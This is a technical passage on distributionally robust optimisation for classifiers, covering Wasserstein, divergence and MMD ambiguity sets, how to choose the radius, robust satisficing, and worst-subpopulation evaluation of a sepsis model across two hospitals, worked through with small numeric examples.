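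Some WILDS scores are closer to a worst case. For example, accuracy in the worst of five regions is the lowest accuracy that a network could have on any mixture of those regions, so it corresponds to a small ambiguity set containing only mixtures of regions already in the data. Camelyon17 has no equivalent score because its test patches all come from one hospital. With a second test hospital, the lower of the two accuracies would be the minimum over all mixtures of their patients, but accuracy could be even lower at a hospital with a new stain or scanner.

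## Training against every distribution within a set distance

A laboratory can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to prepare a tumour classifier for unknown hospitals, whose slides it cannot train on. It looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of distributions near the training sample. The set is often a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of that sample.

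### The ball and the simplest bound

Let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$. For a radius $\rho$, training solves the minimax problem

$$\min_h\;\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big].$$

The supremum is taken over infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that, for many losses, the supremum equals the optimal value of a finite convex problem, often a linear program. Earlier methods used global optimisation, which was slow and could miss the worst case.

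Suppose a training set has two positive examples, with feature values $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$, and a classifier predicts positive when $x>0$. The loss on a positive example is the hinge loss $\max(0,1-2x)$, which is 0.6 for the first example and 0 for the second, so the mean loss is 0.30. The loss changes by at most 2 per unit of $x$.

If $Q$ is within 0.1 of the sample, some transport plan turns the sample into $Q$ by moving its mass an average distance of at most 0.1. The loss rises by at most 2 per unit moved, so

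$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;0.30+2\times0.1=0.50.$$

The worst case reaches this limit. Each example carries half the mass, so moving the first one from 0.2 to 0 uses the whole allowance, raising its loss to 1 and the mean loss to 0.50. Moving the second example would use some of the allowance without raising the mean, because that example's loss stays at 0 until it has moved by 0.3.

The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate. The classifier makes no errors on the training sample, but the bound guarantees only that it misclassifies at most 50% of any distribution in the ball.

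### From the ball to a penalty or a search

The usual way to solve the inner problem is to replace the limit on movement with a price. If $c(z,z_0)$ is the cost of moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$, the worst-case loss equals

$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(z_i)\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

This is the dual problem, where $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of movement. For a fixed $\gamma$, each training example moves, independently of the others, to the point where its loss minus its movement penalty is highest. The dual therefore replaces a search over all distributions with $n$ searches, each over a single input, plus one over $\gamma$.

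In the example, the loss on a positive input rises by 2 per unit as the input moves left. If the penalty $\gamma$ per unit moved is below 2, the loss rises faster than the penalty however far the input moves, so $\phi_\gamma$ is infinite. If $\gamma$ is 2 or more, the rise in loss never exceeds the penalty, so $\phi_\gamma$ is the original loss. The expression in braces is then $0.1\gamma+0.30$, which is smallest at $\gamma=2$ and again gives 0.50.

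For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a hinge loss, the steepest slope is $\|w\|$. If only the inputs can move, the robust problem becomes

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+\rho\,\|w\|.$$

This is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, a standard defence against overfitting. In DRO, the strength of the penalty is the distance that the data may move.

The steepest slope of a deep network is hard to compute, and the worst-case problem is intractable at an arbitrary radius. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore fix the price $\gamma$ instead of the radius and typically use a squared distance as the cost. One training step goes as follows:

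1. The program draws a labelled training example.
2. Starting from that example, it climbs the gradient to find an input where the loss minus $\gamma$ times the moving cost is as high as possible. Changing the label has infinite cost, so only the input moves.
3. It updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input.

For example, if we replace the hinge loss with the smooth logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-2x})$, let the cost be half the squared distance, and set $\gamma=10$, the search moves the example at 0.2 to 0.11 and the one at 0.8 to 0.76. The example closer to the boundary moves further because the loss is steeper there.

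The search in step 2 is reliable if the penalty $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of distance. The function being maximized then has a single peak, at least for the transport cost in this example. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius, so Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness. Finding the worst input is NP-hard in networks with ReLU units, which have kinks, so they recommend smooth units. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. They report that the method matched or beat existing heuristics against imperceptible perturbations.

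Those heuristics, known as adversarial training, usually limit how far each data point can move, whereas a Wasserstein-1 ball limits only the average distance. With a limit of 0.1 on each point, the two hinge losses in the small example would become 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.40. The ball gives a mean of 0.50 because the point with the higher loss can move farther if the other stays in place.

### What each kind of ball contains

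An f-divergence ball around a sample can only reweight the observed examples, since the KL divergence, for instance, is infinite if $Q$ puts mass anywhere else. With a KL radius of 0.02, the worst case in the example raises the weight of the first example from 50% to about 60%, which raises the mean loss from 0.30 to 0.36. The mean loss cannot exceed 0.60, the highest loss in the sample, at any radius.

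Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn object that a KL ball around a finite sample cannot contain the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. A Wasserstein ball can contain it because the ball includes distributions over values that do not appear in the sample.

A ball based on MMD allows the sample points to be both reweighted and moved. If $Q$ is within MMD $r$ of the sample, the average of any test function with kernel norm 1 differs by at most $r$ between $Q$ and the sample. The average loss therefore differs by at most $r\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$, where $\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the kernel norm of the loss. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, showed that MMD robustness is roughly equivalent to penalising this norm. The equivalence is rough because the kernel's feature space contains points that are not the average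 feature vector of any probability distribution.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between any two distributions is at most $\sqrt2$. A ball of radius 0.1 around the sample therefore contains every distribution obtained by moving 7% of its points, no matter how far. The worst-case hinge loss on unbounded inputs is then infinite. Gaussian MMD robustness thus works only for losses that the kernel's class of smooth functions can represent.

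Energy distance is twice the squared MMD under a distance-based kernel, so an energy ball of radius $r$ is an MMD ball of radius $\sqrt{r/2}$. In one dimension the penalty has a simple form. The change in average loss is the integral of the loss's slope $\ell'$ times the gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, and half the energy distance is the integral of that gap squared. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

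$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\sqrt{\tfrac r2}\,\Big(\int \ell'(x)^2\,dx\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The penalty depends on the slope everywhere, not just where it is steepest.

Energy balls also let a small share of the mass move farther than Wasserstein balls of the same radius do. Moving a share $a$ of the mass a distance $t$ across a gap in the data gives a Wasserstein distance of $at$ and an energy distance of $2a^2t$. The sample $\{0,0.8\}$ is at a distance of 0.1 from the training sample by both measures. If the feature must lie between −1 and 1, the worst mean loss is 0.50 in the Wasserstein ball of that radius and 0.82 in the energy ball. In the worst distribution in the energy ball, 19% of the mass has moved to −1 and the rest is where it was in the training sample.

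| Ball | What can change | Penalty on the mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence, small radius | Weights of observed examples | About $\sqrt{\text{radius}}$ × a constant × standard deviation of the loss |
| Wasserstein-1 | Weights and positions | At most radius × steepest slope of the loss |
| MMD | Weights and positions | At most radius × kernel norm of the loss |
| Energy distance, one dimension | Weights and positions | At most $\sqrt{\text{radius}/2}$ × root of the integrated squared slope |

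*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2022) reviews the results behind the first row. For KL divergence the constant is $\sqrt2$, so the penalty in the example is $\sqrt{0.04}\times0.3=0.06$, which agrees with the rise from 0.30 to 0.36.

### Choosing the radius

The radius has to cover the gap between the training sample and the source distribution, plus the gap between the source distribution and the one the model is later used on. Source data can be used to estimate only the first gap.

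Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn handle the first gap by choosing a radius at which the ball contains the source distribution with, say, 95% probability, so the worst-case loss is an upper confidence limit on the true loss. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give the order of the required radius as $n^{-1/\max\{2,d\}}$ in $d$ dimensions. For 1,000 examples spread evenly over a cube in 15 dimensions, the average distance between the source and its own sample is at least 0.15, by the earlier volume argument. With a slope of 2, covering that distance adds 0.30 to the bound, which makes it twice the mean loss in the example even without any shift.

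Smaller radii can be enough if the ball doesn't have to contain the whole source distribution. Li and colleagues cite results for linear models in which a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives a valid guarantee. For an MMD ball with a Gaussian kernel, Zeng and Lam use

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 0.11 for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence in any number of dimensions. The kernel norm of the loss also affects the penalty, though, and it may be large when there are many dimensions.

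All these radii shrink to zero as the sample grows. Li and colleagues conclude that training against such a ball mainly prevents overfitting and gives little protection against a substantial shift.

No amount of source data can determine the right radius. Suppose one laboratory will sell its classifier to hospitals exactly like its own, and another will sell to hospitals whose scanners shift every feature by 0.5. If both laboratories draw their training samples from the same source distribution, any rule that computes a radius from the sample will produce the same distribution of radii for both. Cross-validation on the source doesn't help either, because the held-out examples have not shifted, so it tends to favour whichever radius works best without a shift.

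The information needed to choose the ball has to come from somewhere else. A laboratory with data from several past hospitals could measure the distances between them and use the largest as the radius, assuming the next hospital will be no more unusual. It could also use what it knows about how the data might go wrong. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, match the kind of ball to the kind of error. For measurement noise with a known limit, they suggest a ball in which no single example moves further than that limit, and for outliers, a total variation ball with a radius equal to the share of outliers.

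Another option is to specify in advance both the direction and the size of the shift. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) uses this approach to choose sites for an experiment whose results will guide policy elsewhere. Bouyamourn reanalysed an education experiment in Tennessee, assuming that the participating schools were better off than those where the policy would apply. Choosing schools by the robust method gave lower bias and lower worst-case error than existing methods did, but the comparison simulated the kind of shift that the method assumes.

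If the chosen radius is too small, the guarantee can fail as soon as the test distribution falls outside it. Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a model with an MMD radius of 0.5 and tested it on increasingly perturbed data. Its loss began to exceed the guaranteed limit at about the perturbation level where the measured MMD passed 0.5.

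### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, object that training with an f-divergence ball can return the same classifier as ERM. Under the 0–1 loss, reweighting within the ball can raise the error only by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary training error, and no radius reverses the ranking of two classifiers. With a KL radius of 0.02, for example, a classifier with 10% training error has a worst-case error of 16.5%, and one with 12% has a worst-case error of 19.0%.

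A graded loss doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Where a classifier is undecided between two labels, both have the same loss, so the worst case doesn't favor either one. A classifier flexible enough to fit each input separately therefore still chooses the more common label, and robust training changes its confidence but not its decisions.

One alternative is a Wasserstein ball, which includes distributions whose examples have moved. Suppose one classifier has its boundary at 0 and another has its boundary at −0.5. Both classify the training examples at 0.2 and 0.8 correctly, so both have a worst-case error of zero in any KL ball. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the first has a worst-case error of 50%. The second has 14%, because the nearest mass would have to move 0.7 to cross its boundary. Training against a Wasserstein ball can therefore favor one of two classifiers that ERM ranks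 equally.

Another reply is to reweight whole groups rather than individual examples. In the earlier example with older and younger patients, model A had a source error of 8.0% and model B had 10.4%. With a KL ball over individual patients, B never ranks ahead of A, but reweighting the two age groups as blocks leads to choosing B. GroupDRO works this way, by minimising the loss in the worst group. Kim and colleagues point out that a change in the mix of groups can take the target far from the source by the usual distances, so a small ball around the source would miss it. GroupDRO usually needs a group label for each training example.

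### The cost in average performance

Suppose a second classifier in the hinge-loss example has a mean loss of 0.38 but a slope of only 1. At a radius of 0.1, its worst-case loss is 0.48, against 0.50 for the first classifier, so DRO selects it. If no shift occurs, the laboratory has a loss of 0.38 instead of 0.30. At any radius below 0.08, DRO would select the first classifier.

Zeng and Lam cite experiments in which robust training lowered average performance, but also one in which it helped because there were very few training examples. They also prove that an MMD-robust model's average loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

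$$\frac{2KM}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $K$ limits the size of the kernel (1 for a Gaussian) and $M$ is the kernel norm of the best model's loss. The bound doesn't depend on what other models were available, whereas the usual bounds for ERM grow with the flexibility of the whole class.

This answers the objection only for radii that shrink as data accumulate. If a laboratory keeps the radius at 0.1 to prepare for a new scanner, the extra 0.08 remains however much source data it collects. Whether the fixed radius is worthwhile depends on how likely the shift is, and the minimax problem includes no probabilities for shifts.

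### Setting a target loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing avoids the choice of a radius. The modeller states an acceptable mean loss $\tau$, and training looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

The number $k$ is the model's fragility, the most its loss can rise above the target per unit of shift. With $\tau=0.35$, only the first of the two classifiers just compared is acceptable, with a fragility of 2. With $\tau=0.40$, both are acceptable, and the method picks the second because its fragility is only 1. A hospital may find it easier to say how much accuracy it would give up than how far its patient population will shift. But the choice of $\tau$ still determines how cautious the model is, and the hospital cannot tell from source data which value is right.

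Cui and colleagues apply the idea to confident mistakes. They compare two classifiers that both assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to two positive cases. For two negative cases, classifier A assigns 0.2 and 0.7, and classifier B assigns 0.1 and 0.8. Accuracy and AUC are 0.75 for both, although B is more confident in its mistake.

Their Fragility Index is the smallest $k$ for the ranking error, which is the probability given to a negative case minus the probability given to a positive one. Both classifiers have an average ranking error of −0.3. With a target of −0.2 and KL divergence as the distance, the index is about 0.40 for A and 0.70 for B. On medical diagnosis tasks, Cui and colleagues found that training to reduce fragility kept accuracy competitive. It also lowered average costs relative to ERM in a simulated workflow that divided the work between doctors and a model.

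Li and colleagues ask how these methods perform at one actual target, which earlier theory had mostly neglected. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of the loss. Apart from terms for sampling error and for the difference between the two domains' best achievable losses, their upper bounds on the excess loss at the target are:

| Method | Term that depends on the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
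| ERM | $L$ × distance from source to target | None |
| DRO | $L$ × distance from the ball to the target | Grows with the radius |
| Robust satisficing | $k$ × distance from source to target | Grows with the target loss |

If $L=2$ and the target is 0.3 away, the first term is 0.6 for ERM. With a radius of 0.1, the nearest distribution in the ball is 0.2 from the target, so the term is 0.4 for DRO. For a satisficing model with $k=1$, it is 0.3. Each robust method also adds its own penalty, so neither is always better.

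Whether DRO or robust satisficing has the tighter bound depends on what the modeller knows. DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, because the size directly determines the radius. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the modeller badly underestimates the size. In simulated inventory problems, satisficing also cost less than DRO when the modeller had greatly underestimated the rise in demand and early orders were cheap. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed once the modeller overestimated the rise.

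### Realistic worst cases

A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that no hospital would produce. One might contain slide images with faint pixel patterns that raise the loss but correspond to no real tissue. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, argue that practical approximations to Wasserstein robustness include many such cases and are therefore too conservative.

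One method builds the ambiguity set from a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples like those in the data. The set contains every version of this network whose reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a limit. This loss measures how well the network can rebuild real examples after noise or compression. Training alternates between changing the network, within the limit, to make its examples harder to classify, and training the classifier on those examples.

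Wen and Yang prove that the limit also bounds the KL divergence from the original distribution to the generated one, apart from terms that do not depend on the generator's adjustable weights. Because the divergence is taken in this direction, the generated distribution must cover everything the original covers, but it can also produce new kinds of example, unlike distributions in the KL balls described earlier, which cannot put mass where the data have none. Wen and Yang report better results on shifted data than other DRO methods that use generative models, for both series prediction and image classification.

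The guarantee covers only distributions the generator can produce. A generator trained on slides from three hospitals may be unable to reproduce the stain used at a fourth, whatever its weights are set to. The method also needs enough data to train a good generator, so it is less suitable for small samples than a penalty on the slope.

### Placing the set near the target

When a sample from the target is available, the modeller can move the ball towards it and use robustness only for what remains uncertain. Awad and Atia (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, do this with reweighting and MMD. They weight the labelled source examples so that their inputs resemble the target's, and then protect against every distribution within an MMD radius of the weighted sample. In practice they choose the weights $w_i$ and the model together, to minimise

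$$\frac1{n_S}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i)+\epsilon\,\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}+\beta\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\text{weighted source inputs},\,\text{target inputs}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the weighted source has to resemble the target.

Unlike a ball around the source, this one has a radius that the data can justify. With a Gaussian kernel and weights of at most $B$, Awad and Atia use

$$\epsilon=\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{B^2}{n_S}+\tfrac1{n_T}}+\sqrt{\tfrac1{n_T}}\Big)\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big),$$

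where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sizes of the two samples. With 10,000 source examples, 1,000 target inputs, $B=5$ and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.31. It has to cover only sampling error, because the target inputs reveal the shift. The argument depends on covariate shift and on bounded weights, which require the source to cover the target.

One experiment used a simulated regression problem with one input and added noise to the test inputs. At a noise level of 0.8, the method's average squared error was 0.556, against 1.540 for DRO centred on the unweighted source. The true function lies between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would give an error of about 1 at most, and ordinary DRO did worse than that on a target this far from the source. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem well, because about 95% of the target inputs were below 0, compared with about 2% of the source inputs, and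 the ideal weights have no upper limit.

Kim and colleagues place their set around the target inputs and build the missing labels from several source models. Their method works as follows:

1. A network trains on all the labelled source data and supplies the features.
2. The program draws ten random subsamples of the source, each a fifth of its size, and fits a simple classifier to each. With several real source domains, it could fit one classifier per domain.
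3. Each unlabelled target example receives a mixture of the ten classifiers' predictions as its label.
4. The program shifts the mixture towards the classifiers that disagree most with the current model, and moves each target example's features up to a distance $\epsilon_1$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. The final classifier trains on these harder examples, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

The method needs labelled source data and a small unlabelled target sample. In the main experiments, it also used ten labelled target examples per class to choose the two radii. The same number of labelled target examples was available to the competing methods.

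The first three columns of the table give accuracies (%) on digits with only ten unlabelled target images per class. For these, the method builds on STAR, an existing adaptation method. In the last three columns, it builds on plain source classifiers, and the source data contain a misleading association, such as one between a bird's type and the background.

| Method | House numbers → MNIST | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | Birds | Faces | Coloured digits |
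|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | 61.2 | 74.3 | 51.1 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Best other adaptation method | 66.8 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 59.0 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 91.3 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| The same, tuned without target labels | 85.1 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |

On digits, the gain is largest when the source is house numbers, and most of that gain remains when no target labels are used for tuning. The labels still matter, because tuning with ten per class uses as many labelled target images as the method had unlabelled ones. From USPS to MNIST, tuning without labels cut the lead over the best other method from 6.0 points to 0.6.

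The other three columns are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues divide each dataset into four groups by label and misleading attribute, and use the smallest group as the target. Every target image therefore has the same label. A classifier that always predicted that label would score 100%, so high accuracy on the target does not show that a classifier can still tell the two classes apart. Having only one class in the target is also an extreme case of unequal class proportions, which probably explains why DANN did worse than ERM on birds and faces.

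Coloured digits show the limit of building labels from source models. If all ten classifiers rely on colour, so does every mixture of them, and the set excludes a target where the link between colour and label is reversed. A version of GroupDRO trained on labelled images from that target reached 73.1% on it.

With 100 unlabelled target images per class, the input radius $\epsilon_1$ had a moderate effect, and accuracy was high at both 0.2 and 0.4. With ten per class, accuracy changed sharply at radii of 0.6 and above. A suitable radius also depends on the scale of the network's features, so it doesn't carry over from one network to another.

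A hospital with a few labelled records of its own and access to a large medical centre's data can use both datasets. Şen and colleagues put one ball around each dataset and protect only against distributions that lie in both balls. The worst-case loss over this overlap is at most the smaller of the two separate worst cases, so adding a second source can make the model less cautious. Even deciding whether the balls overlap can be NP-hard, so they use an approximation. It stayed close to the exact answer where they could compute both. In one classification test, it roughly halved the shortfall of models that used a single ball.

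Adaptation alone does not protect against adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. It aims to minimize the average loss on the target distribution, which can be very low even when many examples lie close to the classifier's boundary. If every target example is on the correct side of the boundary but within 0.01 of it, the target error is 0%, but an attacker who can move each input by more than 0.01 can raise the error to 100%. Matching the features more closely does not increase the distance between the examples and the boundary.

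Awad and Atia say that adaptation methods generally produce models vulnerable to noise, which is a milder form of the same weakness. In their simulation, reweighting without robustness had a higher error than their combined method at every noise level. The perturbations in Kim and colleagues' training should help in the same way, but they apply to features instead of pixels, and their experiments tested shifts between datasets, not deliberate attacks.

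## Assessing a fixed medical model without new data

A regulator that reviews a diagnostic model cannot retrain it, and often has no data from the hospitals that might buy it, but may still want to know how much worse the model could do where doctors work differently. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) shows how to estimate this from labelled test data the regulator already has. Its example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. The model's inputs include whether a doctor ordered certain blood tests, which depends on the hospital's habits as well as the patient.

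### The worst subpopulation of a given size

The user chooses the variables $Z$ whose distribution stays fixed, the variables $W$ that may shift, and a share $s$ of the population. The method then looks for the subpopulation of that size with the highest mean loss. It selects patients only by their values of $W$ and $Z$, and $Z$ must have the same distribution in the subpopulation as among all patients.

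For example, suppose that an evaluation sample contains five equally large groups, which differ in age and in how many tests doctors ordered.

| Age | Tests ordered | Mean loss | Share of all patients | Share of worst 40% | Share of worst 40%, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | None | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Younger | One | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Younger | Several | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 50% |
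| Older | One | 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Older | Several | 0.7 | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The mean loss over all patients is 0.30. If the user holds no distribution fixed, the 40% of patients with the highest mean loss are the two older groups, whose mean loss is 0.55. But everyone in this subpopulation is older, while only 40% of all patients are, so the 0.55 combines the effect of different testing with the effect of an older population.

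To keep the age distribution fixed, the method takes the worst 40% of younger patients and the worst 40% of older patients separately. The mean loss is 0.183 for the selected younger patients and 0.7 for the older ones, which gives a combined mean of $0.6\times0.183+0.4\times0.7=0.39$. At this share, a change in test ordering alone can raise the mean loss from 0.30 to 0.39, and only an older population could raise it to 0.55. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with a real diagnostic model. When they let all its inputs shift, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample.

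In general, let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the mean loss of patients with given values of $W$ and $Z$, and let $h(W,Z)$ be the fraction of them that the method selects. The worst-case risk is

$$R_s=\sup_{0\le h\le1}\frac1s\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big]=s.$$

If $Z$ is empty, this is the conditional value-at-risk of $\mu$, a measure that banks use for the average of their worst outcomes.

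With an f-divergence ball over individual examples, the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error. Selecting patients by $W$ and $Z$ instead of by their own losses avoids this problem. If the losses in the table are error rates, a method that could pick out individual mistakes would put them all into the worst 40% and give an error of 75%, no matter which patients they affected.

### The same set as a divergence ball

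The worst-case risk is also the highest risk in an ambiguity set. Among patients with the same $Z$, any value of $W$ can be at most $1/s$ times as common in a subpopulation of share $s$ as in the full group. With $s=0.4$, the limit is 2.5. The logarithm of the largest ratio between the two frequencies is a divergence, written $D_\infty$, so the method searches a ball of radius $\log(1/s)$, here about 0.92, around the observed distribution of $W$ given $Z$. Like a KL ball, this ball contains only reweighted versions of the data.

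The model's mean loss at a new hospital is at most 0.39 if the hospital has the same age distribution, if the model's mean loss for patients of a given age and number of tests is the same there, and if no ratio exceeds 2.5. The regulator can't check these conditions without data from that hospital.

### Estimating the worst case

With five groups, the regulator could average the losses in each group and do the calculation by hand. Real records have continuous variables such as age, and few patients share the same values. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore use a dual formula,

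$$R_s=\min_\eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\eta(Z)+\frac{\max\{\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z),\,0\}}{s}\right].$$

The best $\eta(Z)$ is a conditional quantile, the cutoff that separates the worst share $s$ of patients with that $Z$ from the rest. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.1 for younger patients and 0.7 for older ones. A third of younger patients exceed their cutoff, by 0.1 each, so their term is $0.1+\tfrac13(0.1)/0.4=0.183$, as before.

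The estimator works as follows:

1. The program splits the evaluation data into several parts and sets one aside.
2. On the other parts, it fits a regression $\hat\mu$ that predicts a patient's loss from $W$ and $Z$.
3. On the same data, it fits a second regression $\hat\eta$ that predicts the cutoff from $Z$.
4. In the part set aside, it selects the patients whose predicted loss exceeds their cutoff. It sets $\hat h_i=1$ for them and $\hat h_i=0$ for the others.
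5. It repeats this for every part and computes

$$\hat R_s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat\eta_i+\frac{\hat h_i(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)}{s}+\frac{\hat h_i(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)}{s}\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the patient's actual loss.

The last term is the debiasing step. Regressions usually pull extreme predictions towards the average, so without this term the estimate would tend to be too low. Suppose the age distribution may shift and the regression predicts 0.6 instead of 0.7 for the worst group. The first two terms then give 0.50. The selected patients' actual losses average 0.05 more than predicted, and adding this difference gives the correct value of 0.55.

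$\hat\mu_i$ cancels out of the formula, so the predicted losses only determine which patients to select. If the program selects exactly a share $s$ at every value of $Z$, the cutoffs cancel too, and $\hat R_s$ is the mean actual loss of the selected patients. Small errors in $\hat\mu$ do little harm because they mostly misplace patients whose expected loss is close to the cutoff. Large errors can do more harm. For example, if the regression ranked the group with loss 0.2 above the group with loss 0.4, the estimate would be 0.45 instead of 0.55, and the debiasing step would not correct it.

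Subbaswamy and colleagues present a proof that the error of their estimate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even if the two regressions converge more slowly, and they derive confidence intervals from this result. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) disputes a similar claim about an earlier estimator, apparently this one. It argues that the estimator is not properly debiased and that the proof contains errors, and proposes a different estimator. The dispute is a reason to be cautious about the confidence intervals, but it doesn't affect the definition of worst-case risk.

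With the age distribution fixed, the method should take only 80% of the older patients with an expected loss of 0.7. To break the tie between them, the program adds a tiny random number to each predicted loss. This changes the worst-case risk by at most the largest number the program can add, which was 0.00001 in the sepsis experiment.

The method requires the model's predictions and labelled evaluation data that record $W$ and $Z$. It doesn't need the model's internal features or any sample from a target. But small shares require a lot of data. With 10,000 patients, a share of 10% leaves about 1,000. If the model is wrong about 10% of those, the 95% margin is roughly 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same error rate in the full sample.

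### The sepsis models at two hospitals

The data cover 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, Hospital A, over four years. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest to train two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Both models used the same 17 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics.

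The "classical" model was trained in the ordinary way. The "robust" model was trained with a method from *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, by Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, designed to keep predictions stable when test-ordering patterns change. The method weights each training record by the inverse of the estimated probability of its test orders, given the patient's demographics and whether they had sepsis. In the weighted data, test orders are almost unrelated to sepsis, so the model is less likely to learn to treat an order as a sign of the disease.

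In their evaluation, Subbaswamy and colleagues let test orders shift but held demographics and sepsis status fixed. They checked the estimates against 96,574 visits to Hospital B, a second hospital in the same network.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a lactate test | 11% | 23% |
| Patients given a white blood cell count | 73% | 72% |
| Patients with sepsis | 2.1% | 2.8% |
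| Female patients | 42% | 39% |

When the worst subpopulation was set to 39% of Hospital A's data, its test-ordering rate was 23%, the same as Hospital B's. The classical model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A. Its accuracy at Hospital B was close to its estimated accuracy in that subpopulation, and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, but it covers only one hospital. Matching the average ordering rate doesn't ensure that Hospital B belongs to the ambiguity set, because some kinds of patient could be tested far more than 2.6 times as often there. Accuracy could also have fallen because sepsis was 0.7 percentage points more common at Hospital B. A model that missed most cases would lose up to 0.7 points of accuracy from that alone, which may matter because the fall predicted for a doubling of test orders was small.

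The robust model did better than the other in the comparison, and its advantage grew as the share shrank, but the difference was significant only at shares of 10% or less. Shares this small represent extreme shifts. If the test is about equally common in every demographic group, a share of 10% allows for a hospital that gives it to nine in ten patients without sepsis.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the classical model with qSOFA, a simple warning score that many hospitals use. Even in each of the classical model's own worst subpopulations, it was significantly more accurate than qSOFA. They conclude that the classical model is safe relative to standard care under a wide range of test-ordering patterns. This seems too strong because accuracy is a poor measure for a rare disease. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would still be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A. The same method could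 use a loss that penalised missed cases more heavily, which would be more informative.

As the worst subpopulation's share of the data decreased, the correlation between sepsis and test orders weakened. The model is therefore likely to lose accuracy at hospitals that test widely instead of only when they suspect sepsis.

The result can be interpreted as the effect of a new testing policy only if $Z$ includes everything that influences both test orders and the model's other inputs. If doctors at Hospital A order the test mainly for patients with a fever, selecting more tested patients also selects more patients with a fever, even when age and sepsis status are held fixed. But a hospital that started testing everyone would have no more fevers than before, so the estimate would describe a different change from the one the regulator had in mind.

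### Limiting the change to a plausible one

The simplest alternative to a worst-case search is to reweight the evaluation data to match a chosen population. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) does this to evaluate a fixed model under different demographic proportions. In the five-group example, raising the share of older patients from 40% to 60% gives a mean loss of 0.38. Because the regulator chooses this one change, the test avoids an absurd worst case, but it could miss a more harmful change.

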